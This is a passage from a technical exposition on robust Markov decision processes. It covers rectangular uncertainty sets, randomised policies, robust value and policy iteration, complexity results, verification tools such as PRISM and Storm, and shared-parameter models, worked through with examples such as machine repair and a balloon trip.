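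Choosing the policy at the same time is harder. The linear program for an ordinary MDP minimises the sum of the values while requiring V(s) to be at least the value of each action. In a robust MDP, the value of an action is a minimum over distributions, so V(s) only has to be at least the value under one of them. This either-or condition is not convex. Grand-Clément gives a linear program that avoids this problem by covering all deterministic policies at once, but it needs separate variables for each policy, and an MDP with 100 states and 5 actions has 5¹⁰⁰ policies.

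### When randomising helps

In an (s,a)-rectangular set, randomising between two actions cannot improve the guarantee. The adversary can choose the worst distribution for each action separately, so the result is an average of the two actions' guarantees, which is never better than the larger one. Randomising can help when the transition probabilities of different actions in a state depend on the same unknown quantity.

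In an example based on one by Suilen and colleagues, the first action gives a reward of 50 with probability x and 100 otherwise, and the second gives 100 with probability x and 50 otherwise. The decision maker knows only that x lies in [0.1, 0.9]. Always taking the same action guarantees an expected reward of only 55, because x may be 0.9 if that action is the first and 0.1 if it is the second. Choosing between the actions with a fair coin gives an expected reward of 75 whatever x is.

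The gain depends on when the adversary chooses x. In the usual reading of an s-rectangular set, the adversary knows that the decision maker will toss a coin but has to fix x before the coin lands. An adversary who could wait would choose 0.9 after the first action and 0.1 after the second, and the guarantee would fall back to 55. An (s,a)-rectangular set gives the adversary this freedom. If x has a single value that does not depend on the action, the s-rectangular set describes the problem better, and using the (s,a)-rectangular set gives up 20 units of guaranteed payoff.

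Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) showed that the best policy for an s-rectangular set may have to randomise, but needs no memory if the set is convex. Grand-Clément proved that in a state with k independent uncertain quantities, the policy needs to mix at most k + 1 actions, so a single x calls for at most two. The best probabilities can be irrational even when the rewards are whole numbers. In one two-state example, the best probability is √3 − 1, or about 0.73.

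Some s-rectangular problems still have deterministic solutions. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) describes a result by Li and Shapiro that links the existence of such solutions to saddle points, which are pairs of a policy and a model where neither player gains by switching. In the example with x, no deterministic policy is part of a saddle point. If the decision maker always takes the first action, the adversary chooses x = 0.9, and the second action would then yield 95.

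If the set is not convex, memory can help too. Grand-Clément gives an example in which the system returns to the same state every second step. One of two actions then leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing, and the adversary decides at the outset which is which. With γ = 0.9, the best policy without memory chooses between the actions with equal probability each time and guarantees 2.37. A policy that remembers the first outcome can choose the rewarded action from then on, which guarantees 4.29. But if the set also includes every probability between the two extremes, the adversary can make both actions succeed half the time. Past outcomes then don't help in choosing an action, and the best guarantee drops to 2.37.

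### Adversaries who choose once and adversaries who choose repeatedly

The policy with memory did well in the last example because the adversary could not change the probabilities later. An adversary free to choose again at every visit would limit the policy to 0.45, the expected value of the first toss, because the policy's later actions are all predictable. The model is called static if the adversary fixes the probabilities once, and dynamic if it may change them at each step.

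If the uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular and the policy has no memory, an adversary who may change the transition probabilities between visits to a state is no stronger than one who must keep them fixed. Once the policy is chosen, the first adversary faces an ordinary MDP. Its states are the original states, its actions are the distributions that the set allows, and its reward is the decision maker's loss. An ordinary MDP has an optimal policy that makes the same choice at every visit to a state, so this adversary has an optimal strategy that keeps the probabilities fixed.

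Grand-Clément extends the result to s-rectangular sets, where the adversary sees the current state but not the chosen action. If the set is also convex, the best robust value is the same whether or not the adversary can change the probabilities over time, even if the decision maker can use memory. If the set is not rectangular, an adversary who can change the probabilities may be strictly stronger than one who cannot.

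A rectangular analysis therefore protects against both errors in the estimates and drift in the machine's probabilities from week to week, provided the probabilities stay inside the set. However, the standard robust policy does not adapt to new data. If a thousand further repairs show that r is close to 0.9, the policy stays the same unless the engineer rebuilds the set and solves the problem again.

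### The machine's worst case

The set for the machine is (s,a)-rectangular, because a belongs to normal operation and r to the degraded state. In the degraded state the adversary prefers immediate failure to recovery, so it sets r to its lowest value, 0.65. In normal operation it prefers degradation to a finished task, so it sets a to its highest value, 0.15. The equations become

g = 0.65·f + 0.35

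f = 0.15·g

Starting from f = 0 and applying the two equations in turn gives 5.25%, then 5.76%, then 5.81%. The limit is 0.15 · 0.35 / (1 − 0.0975), or 5.82%. Each round multiplies the remaining error by 0.0975, the probability of degrading and recovering, which acts as the discount factor here. The worst case gives about 582 failures per 10,000 tasks, compared with 217 in the nominal model.

So far the operator has had no choice to make. Now suppose a second repair procedure becomes available, with a nominal recovery probability of 0.78 and a range of [0.75, 0.81]. The table gives the probability of failure for each procedure if the operator always uses it.

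| Repair | Range for r | Best case | Nominal | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.65 to 0.95 | 0.26% | 2.17% | 5.82% |
| Second | 0.75 to 0.81 | 0.99% | 2.39% | 4.23% |

The ordinary optimal policy keeps the first repair. In the degraded state, the robust Bellman equation compares 0.65f + 0.35 for the first repair with 0.75f + 0.25 for the second. The second expression is smaller whenever f is less than 1, so the robust policy switches to the second repair. The switch causes about 21 extra failures per 10,000 tasks if the nominal values are correct and prevents about 159 in the worst case.

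If every value in each range is equally likely, the first repair has the higher recovery probability 57% of the time. The robust policy still chooses the other repair, because only the lowest value in each range affects its choice. This suits an operator who must keep failures below 5% much better than one who wants the fewest failures on average.

The robust policy also tends to choose the option with more data. By Hoeffding's inequality at 90% confidence, a margin of 0.03 requires about 1,660 recorded repairs, while the wide range for the first repair corresponds to only 67. If the engineer recorded about 600 uses of the first repair and 80% of them succeeded, its lower bound would rise to 0.75, the same as the second repair's. With a few more records at the same success rate, the robust policy would switch back to the first repair.

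### Policies that share a worst case

Policies with the same worst case can still perform very differently. Suppose a contractor offers a third repair that succeeds with probability exactly 0.75. Its worst-case failure probability is 4.23%, the same as the second repair's, but the second repair is never worse and usually better. An algorithm that compares only worst cases may return either.

Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, object that the environment is often not adversarial. Wind, for example, does not respond to a drone's flight plan. They give an example with two states, where only the second gives a reward. One action moves from the first state to the second with probability ξ and another with probability 2ξ, where ξ lies anywhere in [0, 0.5]. If ξ = 0, neither action ever leaves the first state, so every policy has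 a robust value of 0. For every other ξ, the second action is better. At ξ = 0.25 with γ = 0.9, always taking the second action is worth 4.5, while always taking the first is worth 2.9.

Abate and colleagues' remedy uses dominance. One policy strictly dominates another if it does at least as well in every model in the set and better in at least one. A policy is best-effort if no other policy strictly dominates it. They prove that, for s-rectangular sets, some policy is always both best-effort and optimal in the worst case. This is because replacing a policy with one that dominates it never weakens the worst-case guarantee, so any policy that dominates an optimal one is also optimal in the worst case.

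To find such a policy, their algorithm first computes all robust optimal policies. If there are several, it keeps those that do best under the most favourable probabilities. If these still tie, it compares derivatives and keeps the policies whose value rises fastest as the probabilities move from the worst model towards the best one. In the two-state example, the value of the second action rises twice as fast from ξ = 0, so this comparison alone would select it.

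One test of the method used a robot crossing a slippery grid in as few steps as possible. The robot could make each move in two ways. One had a fixed probability of slipping, and the other had an interval whose upper end was that same probability, so their worst cases were equal but the second could slip less often. PRISM, a widely used MDP analysis program, tended to keep whichever action came first in the model. It chose the better action in 21–23% of states when that action came second, and in 85–90% when it came first. A second run that optimised the best case raised the figure to 100% every time. On a grid with 10,000 states, this increased the running time from about 49 to 54 seconds in one configuration. In a separate implementation for s-rectangular sets, comparing derivatives had the same effect and added less than 10% to the running time.

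The best-effort criterion does not settle every choice. A fourth repair with a recovery probability anywhere from 0.75 to 0.95 would have the same worst case as the second repair but would not dominate it, because the set includes a model in which the second repair succeeds 81% of the time and the fourth only 75%. Both are best-effort, and the algorithm picks the fourth only because it compares best cases next. The method also breaks only exact ties. If the fourth repair's range started at 0.749, its worst case would be 4.24% instead of 4.23%, and the algorithm would reject it however well it performed in the rest of the range.

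## Algorithms, complexity and tools for robust models

The worst case in the machine example took only a few lines of arithmetic, but models of drones or communication protocols have thousands or millions of states, and a program has to solve the adversary's problem for every action in each state. Value iteration and policy iteration, the two standard algorithms for ordinary MDPs, both have robust versions.

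### Robust value iteration and robust policy iteration

Robust value iteration repeatedly applies the robust Bellman equation. In each round, it uses the current estimate of V to find the worst distribution for each action, then takes the value of the best action in each state as the new estimate.

Finding the worst distributions takes most of the computation. For intervals with equal margins, a general linear-programming solver needs on the order of n^3.5 · L operations for n next states and L bits of input, according to *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026). The sorting method from the previous section needs only about n log n. For sets based on the L1 distance, *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2020) gives a method that runs in nearly linear time.

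An s-rectangular set makes each round harder, because the adversary's choices for different actions depend on each other and the decision maker may need to randomise. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* breaks this problem into a small number of simpler ones that specialised methods solve quickly. Its algorithms are several orders of magnitude faster than commercial solvers, and often only a logarithmic factor slower than ordinary value iteration.

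With discounting, the size of the last update limits the remaining error, so the program can stop once that limit is small enough. Reducing the initial error by a factor of a million takes up to 132 rounds with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and up to 1,375 with γ = 0.99.

Robust policy iteration starts from any deterministic policy and repeats two steps. It first computes the policy's worst-case value in every state, for example with the linear program from the previous section. It then uses those values to compare the actions in each state and switches to the best one. When no switch would help, the current policy is optimal.

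Suppose the machine's operator starts with the first repair. The first evaluation gives a failure probability of f = 5.82%. With this f, a degraded machine fails with probability 38.8% under the first repair and 29.4% under the second, so the algorithm switches to the second. The next evaluation gives f = 4.23%. The first repair still gives the higher failure probability, 37.7% against 28.2%, so the algorithm stops.

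Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, give a short proof that bounds the number of rounds. Define an action's gap as the loss from taking it once and acting optimally afterwards. If the largest gap among the current policy's actions is G, the policy's value is at most G/(1 − γ) below the optimum in any state. Each round multiplies the largest shortfall by at most γ. Let T be the smallest whole number for which γᵀ < (1 − γ)/2. After T rounds, the shortfall is less than G/2. Any policy that uses the action with gap G has a shortfall of at least G in the state where it takes that action, so the algorithm never returns to it. Every T rounds therefore permanently eliminate at least one suboptimal action.

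With 100 states, 5 actions in each and γ = 0.9, at most 400 actions are suboptimal and T is 29, which gives a limit of 11,600 rounds. Actual runs are much shorter. Suilen and Pérez tested both algorithms on robust MDPs used to measure how differently two states of an ordinary MDP behave. With 10,000 states, policy iteration took 7 or 8 rounds and an average of 392 seconds, while value iteration took 143 rounds and 5,298 seconds. Discarding actions that could no longer be optimal cut policy iteration's time by another fifth.

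Policy iteration uses more memory because each round solves one large linear program instead of many small ones. In a test with 160,000 states on a computer with 32 GB of memory, policy iteration ran out of memory during the first evaluation, while value iteration reached the two-hour time limit. The choice of uncertainty sets favoured policy iteration in these tests, because value iteration had to solve a linear program for every state and action in each round. With interval sets, it would only need sorting.

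Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, improve the adversary's choices instead of the policy. In each round, they fix the worst distributions found so far, solve the resulting ordinary MDP, and use its values to re-sort the next states. They argue that the usual order requires a linear program with a variable for every corner of every uncertainty set. Suilen and Pérez's linear program avoids this by using the dual, so both orders are practical.

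### The stochastic game behind a robust MDP

A turn-based stochastic game has two players with opposite aims, who each control different states, while chance determines some of the moves. We can turn a robust MDP into such a game by adding a state for every state-action pair. When the decision maker chooses an action, the game moves to the corresponding added state, where the adversary chooses a distribution from the uncertainty set. Chance then determines the next state according to that distribution. The value of this game is the best robust value.

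If the set of possible transition probabilities is a polytope, the adversary needs to consider only its corners, because the expected value of the next state is linear in the probabilities. The game then has finitely many moves, so existing results for finite games apply, as do algorithms with guaranteed error bounds.

But a polytope can have a very large number of corners. Suppose an action has 21 possible next states, each with a probability between 1/42 and 3/42. At every corner, ten probabilities are at their upper limit, ten are at their lower limit, and one is in the middle, which gives nearly 3.9 million corners. An earlier paper cited a result about games to claim a polynomial running time for interval-like sets. Asadi and colleagues pointed out that this does not follow, because the game can be exponentially larger than the robust MDP.

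*Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) uses game theory without constructing the game explicitly. It combines the decision maker's move and the adversary's move into one update, the robust Bellman update, and finds the adversary's best corner of the uncertainty set by sorting or linear programming, without listing the others. This also works for sets with curved boundaries, such as Euclidean balls, for which the game would have infinitely many moves.

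In tests that maximised the long-run average reward, the new program solved a model with 100 states in under a second, while an earlier program that listed the corners ran out of memory. On a grid with 10,000 states, the new program took 12 seconds, while the earlier one was still running after 15 minutes. Part of the difference may come from the programming language, since the earlier program was in Python and the new one in Java.

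### How hard the problem is

Complexity results usually concern the threshold problem, which is to decide whether some policy has a robust value of at least a given number κ. Suilen and Pérez studied this problem for discounted rewards and polytopes described by linear inequalities.

For (s,a)-rectangular polytopes described by inequalities, the threshold problem is in NP, meaning that a computer can check a proof of a "yes" answer in polynomial time. The proof is a deterministic policy, and the computer checks it by solving the linear program that evaluates the policy. Earlier work had already shown that the problem is in both NP and coNP if the input lists all the corners, so a "no" answer also has a proof that can be checked in polynomial time. But converting inequalities into corners may take exponential time.

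For s-rectangular polytopes, the best policy may have to randomise with irrational probabilities, so a program cannot simply write the policy down and check it. Suilen and Pérez instead wrote the question as a formula about real numbers. The formula states that there are action probabilities and values that satisfy certain inequalities for every distribution in the set. Known algorithms can decide such formulas with polynomial memory, which puts the problem in PSPACE, though they may still need exponential time.

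Suilen and Pérez also gave evidence that even the (s,a)-rectangular case is hard, by converting parity games into robust MDPs. In a parity game, two players move a token around a graph with numbered nodes, and the winner depends on whether the largest number that recurs forever is even or odd. A polynomial-time algorithm for the robust threshold problem would therefore also solve parity games in polynomial time. Computer scientists have tried to find such an algorithm for parity games for decades, and the question was still open when Zhong and Ye wrote in October 2026.

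#### What a fixed discount factor excludes

Policy iteration solves robust MDPs with (s,a)-rectangular polytopic uncertainty sets in polynomial time if the discount factor γ is a fixed constant, such as 0.9. The running time is then measured only against the size of the rest of the input.

The condition excludes problems in which γ is part of the input and may be arbitrarily close to 1. The limit on the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of digits in γ. For example, changing γ from 0.99 to 0.999 adds one digit to the input but raises T, the number of rounds needed to eliminate an action, from 528 to 7,598. The conversion from parity games needs a discount factor that varies with the game, so it does not conflict with the polynomial-time result. The result also does not cover failure probabilities, because they are undiscounted and no finite T exists for γ = 1.

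For some uncertainty sets, the running time does not depend on the number of digits in the probabilities. An algorithm is strongly polynomial if the number of arithmetic operations is at most polynomial in the number of variables and constraints, and its intermediate numbers do not become too long. In January 2026, Asadi and colleagues proved that robust policy iteration is strongly polynomial for a fixed discount factor and (s,a)-rectangular L∞ sets, in which all probabilities for a given action have the same margin. Hoeffding intervals have this form, but Clopper–Pearson intervals generally do not. The proof uses a theorem about the leading binary digits of sums. Aletheia, an AI mathematics agent from Google DeepMind, independently found a stronger version of that theorem.

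Zhong and Ye extended the result to arbitrary intervals, weighted L1 balls and Wasserstein balls. Extending it to all polytopes would be much harder, because any linear program can be rewritten as a robust MDP with a fixed discount factor. The extension would therefore provide a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, whose existence is another famous open problem.

#### One linear program for the policy and its value

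Zhong and Ye also constructed a single linear program that finds the best robust value and all optimal memoryless policies for (s,a)-rectangular polytopes. It contains a copy of the variables for each round of policy iteration, and its objective weights earlier rounds so much more heavily that any optimal solution must carry out the rounds in order. The program avoids both obstacles from the previous section, the either-or condition and the separate variables for every policy.

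The size of this program is polynomial for a fixed discount factor. But with 500 state-action pairs and γ = 0.9, it contains about 14,500 rounds of policy iteration, which usually stops after a few. The program is mainly of theoretical interest, since any future advance in linear programming now applies to robust MDPs too. The construction does not extend to s-rectangular sets, because their optimal value can be irrational even when all inputs are rational. A linear program with rational coefficients cannot produce an irrational optimal value.

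### Guaranteed bounds without discounting

Value iteration for a failure probability has no discount factor to shrink the error in each round, so a small update no longer means that the result is accurate. Suppose a system fails with probability 0.0001 at each step, finishes safely with the same probability, and otherwise continues. Its failure probability is 50%. Starting from 0, the first round of value iteration gives 0.01%, and each later round adds less than that. A program that stops when the value changes by less than 0.001 will report 0.01%. With a tolerance of one in a million, it will stop at about 49.5%, an error 5,000 times the tolerance. Value iteration from 0 approaches the failure probability from below, so stopping early underestimates the risk.

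Meggendorfer and colleagues solve this problem by computing a second sequence that starts above the robust value and decreases. The robust value always lies between the two sequences, so the program can stop when they are close enough.

The upper sequence can get stuck above the true value. Suppose a robot can move between two rooms forever without any reward, or leave for a reward of 1. Both rooms are worth 1. If the upper bound starts at 5, staying appears to be worth 5 and leaving only 1, so further updates never lower the bound. The remedy is to find such loops in advance and merge the states in each, keeping only the actions that leave. In this example, the first update after merging lowers the bound to 1.

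Merging works when all models in the set allow the same transitions, a condition called graph preservation. Otherwise, the adversary may be able to trap the decision maker in one part of a loop, and the states in the loop can have different values. For polytopes that violate this condition, Meggendorfer and colleagues give an efficient method with guaranteed bounds for some objectives, such as maximising total reward. For other objectives, the program may have to consider every possible combination of next states, which can take exponential time.

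The table compares their program, which guarantees an error of at most 10⁻⁶, with PRISM, which stopped when its values changed little between rounds. All four models use probability intervals.

| Model | States | Guaranteed bounds | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FireWire protocol | 46,878 | 78 s | 111 s |
| Frozen lake | 22,500 | 52 s | 25 s |
| Lake swarm | 20,736 | 60 s | 68 s |
| Retransmission protocol | 217,155 | 88 s | 40 s |

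The two programs' values agreed, so PRISM's rule caused no visible error here. The guarantee required computing two sequences but at most roughly doubled the running time. With L1 and Euclidean balls, the new program solved models with over a million states in under a minute.

When the number of steps is limited, the algorithm needs no rule for when to stop iterating. Computing the probability of failure within 1,000 steps takes exactly 1,000 updates, working backwards from the last step. The best action may then depend on how many steps remain.

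### Intervals that include zero

Consider a device that alternates between two states, waiting and testing. It always moves from waiting to testing. A test succeeds with probability q, which ends the process, and otherwise the device returns to waiting. Let w and t be the probabilities of eventual success from the two states. Then

w = t

t = q + (1 − q)·w

Substituting the first equation into the second gives q·t = q. If q is positive, t = 1, so the device is certain to succeed eventually, however small q is. If q = 0, every t satisfies the equation, but the true probability of success is 0, because no transition leads out of the loop. The worst-case probability of success is therefore 1 if q lies in [0.001, 0.1] and 0 if it lies in [0, 0.1], since the adversary can then choose q = 0.

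Analysts who replace a lower bound of zero with a small positive number can change the result greatly. In the example, the worst-case probability of eventual success jumps from 0 to 1. If every test so far has failed, the data cannot show which answer is right, because the failures are consistent with both a zero probability of success and a small enough positive one. A deadline makes the result less sensitive. If the device has only 100 tests, its worst-case probability of success is 0 for a lower bound of zero and 9.5% for a lower bound of 0.001.

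Some uncertainty sets contain no worst model. In an example from Meggendorfer and colleagues, a process moves at each step to one final state with probability p and to another with probability p², and otherwise continues. The probability of ending in the first state is 1/(1 + p) for any positive p, but 0 for p = 0. An adversary who wants the process to end there can always do better by choosing a smaller positive p, so no choice is best.

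#### Temporal-logic requirements

Safety requirements can be more complicated than avoiding a failure state. For example, a drone may have to return to its base repeatedly without ever entering a restricted area. Temporal logic is a formal language for such requirements. A verification program translates the requirement into an automaton, a machine that reads the sequence of states and tracks whether the requirement is satisfied. The program then analyses the automaton and the MDP together.

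Bahmani and colleagues call an interval MDP stable if every possible transition has a lower probability bound above zero. For stable models, the program only has to check which transitions exist to identify the states from which some policy satisfies the requirement with certainty. It then computes the best worst-case probability of reaching these states.

This method can give the wrong answer if some intervals include both zero and positive values, because the adversary can remove and restore transitions during a run. In one example, always taking the same action satisfies the requirement with probability at least 2/3. The adversary can keep the system from reaching a state where success is certain by repeatedly sending it back to the same state, but doing this forever would satisfy the requirement. A program that considers only the probability of reaching a state where success is certain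 would choose another action and report 1/3. Verification therefore has to treat the problem as a game against the adversary.

The automaton must also work in a game. Many automata guess future events, for example that the drone has entered the restricted area for the last time. In a stable model, the program can use automata designed for ordinary MDPs, whose guesses do not lower the probability of success. In an unstable model, the adversary can react to a guess, so the automaton must be able to make its guesses from the past alone, whatever the adversary does. One option is to remove the guesses, but the standard bound on the resulting automaton's size is (s!)² states if the original has s states, or 14,400 for s = 5.

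For stable models, finding the states where success is certain takes time polynomial in the size of the interval MDP. Bahmani and colleagues' general method for unstable models can take exponential time. They tested their algorithms for stable models on drone and spacecraft control problems with up to 14.9 million transitions. On a model with 1,600 states, the algorithm that improves the adversary's choices reached its final values after about five rounds. Their version of value iteration multiplies the upper sequence by a number slightly below 1 in each round to force it down. The result never exceeds the true worst-case probability of success, but the user does not know in advance how close to 1 the multiplier must be for a given accuracy.

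### PRISM and Storm

PRISM can read interval MDPs written in its modelling language. According to Meggendorfer and colleagues, PRISM's robust analysis in December 2024 covered undiscounted total rewards, required positive lower bounds and had no guaranteed stopping rule.

*Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) has since added probability intervals to PRISM-games, a version of PRISM for systems with several decision makers who act at the same time. If the players have directly opposed interests, verification with intervals takes about as long as with exact probabilities. Every possible transition still needs a positive lower bound. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) extends PRISM to robust MDPs in factored form, in which several variables together describe each state.

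Storm, an open-source program with a Python interface, also supports interval MDPs. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) note in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* that this support is still under active development. The user replaces a probability with an interval and chooses either a robust analysis or a cooperative one, in which the unknown probabilities take the values that help the decision maker most.

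Volk and colleagues demonstrate this on a children's board game in which the players try to collect all the fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. The model has 22,469 states. With a fair die, the best policy wins with probability 63.1%. When the probability of each face can vary from 5/36 to 7/36, the best winning probability becomes 43.2% in the robust analysis and 79.6% in the cooperative one. But these analyses allow the die to have a different bias in every state, so the adversary can lower the probability of whichever fruit the players still need. A real die has the same bias throughout the game, so the players' true worst case is at least 43.2% and may well be higher.

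## Uncertain parameters shared between states

Many unknown quantities, like the bias of the die, affect several states in the same way. If a robot uses the same sensor in a thousand positions, the sensor's failure rate affects the transition probabilities of a thousand states. In Schnitzer and colleagues' Mars rover model, a controller sends commands to the rover through two unreliable satellite channels. A command gets through with probability v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the unknown reliabilities of the channels and the weights v₁ and v₂ are known functions of the rover's position.

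A parametric MDP is an MDP whose transition probabilities are formulas in named parameters such as θ₁ and θ₂. Fixing the policy turns it into a parametric Markov chain. Each choice of parameter values gives an ordinary MDP, so a range of plausible values gives an uncertainty set. This set is usually not rectangular, because changing θ₁ changes the probabilities in many states at once. Analysts often ignore this connection and let the adversary choose each state's probabilities separately, which makes the calculation much easier but may make the worst case too pessimistic.

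### What separate treatment loses

Suppose a balloon needs an east wind to reach its destination on the first day and a west wind to return on the second. Independently each day, the wind is from the east with probability p and from the west with probability 1 − p. The crew knows only that p lies in [0.4, 0.6]. The trip succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and falls to its minimum of 0.24 at either end of the range.

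An adversary who can choose p separately for each day picks 0.4 for the first day and 0.6 for the second. The probability of success is then 0.4 · 0.4 = 0.16, which no single allowed value of p can produce. This lower bound is valid, since the true probability is never lower, but it can lead to a bad decision. If a truck would complete the trip with probability 0.20, a planner who treats the days separately would choose the truck, although the balloon succeeds with probability at least 0.24.

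The relative error grows with repetition. The true minimum probability of five successful round trips in a row is 0.24⁵, or about 0.080%, while treating the states separately gives 0.16⁵, or about 0.010%.

Treating states separately gives the true worst case if the same parameter value is worst in every state. For example, if slipping on sand always harms the vehicle from the earlier section, the adversary chooses the highest slip probability in every sandy cell, and the shared uncertainty set contains that model. Separate treatment is also correct if the parameter can change between visits. If the season changes between the balloon's two flights and p can change to any value in its range, the true worst case is 0.16.

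### Why the exact problem is hard

For the balloon, a line of algebra gives the exact minimum. Larger models normally need dynamic programming, which finds an action for each state that is best wherever the process started. With shared parameters, a state may have no action that is best for every starting point.

In an example from Grand-Clément, two states share a parameter p that can lie anywhere in [0, 1], and only the first step earns a reward. The best action in state A earns 1 − p on average. In state B, the decision maker can decline a bet and earn 0, or accept it and earn 2p − 1 on average. If the process always starts in B, it is best to decline, because accepting loses 1 on average when p = 0. If the process instead starts in A or B with equal probability, always declining guarantees only 0, because p may be 1. Accepting half the time earns ½(1 − p) + ¼(2p − 1) = ¼ whatever p is,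 because the bet earns more as A earns less. The best action in B therefore depends on whether the process could have started in A.

Grand-Clément proves that this problem is general. In a model with at least two states and two actions, a compact convex uncertainty set must be s-rectangular if, for every choice of rewards and discount factor, a single policy is optimal for all starting distributions.

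*Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* proves a similar theorem about evaluating a fixed policy, again for compact and convex uncertainty sets. If the robust Bellman equation gives the correct worst-case value for all memoryless policies, rewards, starting distributions and discount factors in [0, 1), then the set is s-rectangular. If the same holds for the version of the equation that minimises separately for each action, the set is (s,a)-rectangular.

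The Bellman equation is exact only if the worst distributions for all states can come from one model in the set. With a discount factor of 0, suitable rewards can make almost any corner of a state's set of distributions the worst choice in that state. The uncertainty set must therefore contain every combination of corners, and convexity adds the points in between. The balloon's set does not meet this condition because the minimum is at p = 0.4 on the first day and at p = 0.6 on the second.

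The theorem needs its convexity condition. For two states with one action each, let (p, q) be the probabilities of moving to the first state. The set {(0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1), (½, ½)} is not rectangular, because it lacks (0, ½). But the model (½, ½) never gives a lower value than all four others, so the Bellman equation still gives the correct worst-case value. Dynamic programming can also be exact for particular rewards without contradicting the theorem, as it is for the vehicle when slipping is always harmful.

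Evaluating even one fixed policy over a general set is NP-hard, as Wiesemann and colleagues proved in 2013, and this remains an obstacle for other methods. Grand-Clément gives a proof based on the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is also NP-hard. That problem asks whether, given n towns and a list of one-way roads, a tour can visit every town exactly once and return to the start.

This problem can be turned into a robust MDP in which each town is a state and the adversary chooses the probability of taking each road. The probabilities of the roads out of each town must sum to 1, as usual. The probabilities of the roads into each town must also sum to 1, which links the states. The process starts in the home town and earns a reward of 1 whenever it is there, so the adversary tries to delay its return.

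Let T be the random time between visits to the home town. The total discounted reward is 1/(1 − E[γᵀ]). Under the condition on incoming roads, the process visits all the towns it can reach equally often in the long run, so the average of T is at most n. Because γᵗ is a convex function of t, E[γᵀ] is at least γⁿ. It equals γⁿ only if every return takes exactly n steps, which is possible only if a tour exists. An algorithm that decides whether the worst-case value is as low as 1/(1 − γⁿ) would therefore solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem. The uncertainty set is an ordinary polytope, so the difficulty comes from the constraints that link states, not from an unusual shape.

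### Factor models and limits on the adversary

Some links between states still allow efficient algorithms. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, study factor models, in which every transition distribution is a mixture of the same r distributions:

P(s′ | s, u) = Σ cᵢ(s, u) · wᵢ(s′), where the sum is over i = 1, …, r.

The distributions wᵢ are called factors. In medicine, for example, the same genetic and demographic influences may affect a patient's transitions from many health states. The mixing weights cᵢ(s, u) are known, but each factor can lie anywhere in its own uncertainty set. Goyal and Grand-Clement call a factor model r-rectangular if the adversary can choose each factor independently of the others.

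The algorithm repeats two steps. It first finds the worst version of each factor, the one with the lowest expected value of the next state. It then averages these worst values with the known weights to find the best action in each state. Each round therefore needs only r minimisations, one for each factor, however many states and actions there are. Some optimal robust policy is always deterministic, which is not guaranteed for general s-rectangular sets.

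Goyal and Grand-Clement compared a factor set with an s-rectangular set in two small models, one of machine repair and one of choosing a patient's drug dose. The table gives the worst-case return of the policy that is optimal in the nominal model, where its return is 100.

| Largest change in any probability | Machine, factor set | Machine, s-rectangular set | Patient, factor set | Patient, s-rectangular set |
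|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 94.4 | 91.7 | 50.3 | 45.8 |
| 0.07 | 92.2 | 88.6 | 41.7 | 37.4 |
| 0.09 | 90.0 | 85.5 | 35.6 | 31.5 |

The factor set gives a higher worst-case return in every case, but the two sets also limit the total change in the probabilities differently. When the policy is optimised for each set, the ranking reverses in the patient model. With changes of up to 0.09, the best worst-case return is 36.6 for the factor set and 38.7 for the s-rectangular set, so the factor set does not lie inside the s-rectangular one. However, the factor policy did better on average when Goyal and Grand-Clement drew 10,000 models at random with changes of up to 0.09. In the patient model, it averaged 73.8 and the s-rectangular policy 64.9.

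Later work by Grand-Clément and others showed that the links between states do not explain the difference in worst cases. If rewards do not depend on the next state, as in both of these models, the worst version of a factor is the same wherever it appears, namely the one with the lowest expected value of the next state. An adversary who could choose the factors separately for each state and action would therefore gain nothing. For any policy, the factor set gives the same worst case as the smallest (s,a)-rectangular set that contains it, so the table in effect compares two rectangular sets of different shapes and sizes.

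An r-rectangular factor model therefore cannot represent the balloon's shared wind probability, because the worst case would then be 0.16. If rewards depend on the next state, the worst version of a factor can differ between states, and the efficient algorithm no longer applies. Grand-Clément proves, with an argument found by ChatGPT, that evaluating a policy in this case is NP-hard even with a single factor.

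Another approach limits how many probabilities can take extreme values. Suppose the engineer in the machine example believes that at most one of a and r differs from its nominal value. The worst case for the first repair is then a = 0.10 and r = 0.65, which gives a failure probability of 3.74%, compared with 5.82% when both can be extreme. In a larger model, the adversary could change the probabilities in at most D states. Its remaining options then depend on how many changes it has made, so an algorithm can add this count to the state and use dynamic programming.

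Such sets are k-rectangular, meaning that the adversary's earlier choices can restrict its later ones in at most k different ways. Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2016) showed, according to Goyal and Grand-Clement, that robust MDPs with these sets and a fixed number of steps can be solved efficiently. A k-rectangular set can represent a shared parameter that has only a few possible values, such as 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 for the wind. A continuous range would generally need infinitely many cases.

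### Splitting the parameter range

Parameter lifting, which Quatmann, Dehnert and colleagues introduced in 2016, first gives each state its own copy of the shared parameter, so that the adversary can choose the copies independently. If the resulting bound is not good enough, the method splits the parameter range into smaller pieces, which limits how far the copies can differ, and computes a bound for each piece. The true parameter lies in one of the pieces, so the worst of these bounds holds for the whole range.

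For the balloon, splitting [0.4, 0.6] in half raises the bound from 0.16 to 0.20. On [0.4, 0.5], for example, the adversary can choose 0.4 for the first day and 0.5 for the second, which gives 0.4 · 0.5 = 0.20. With pieces of width h, the bound is 0.24 − 0.4h, so four pieces give 0.22 and eight give 0.23.

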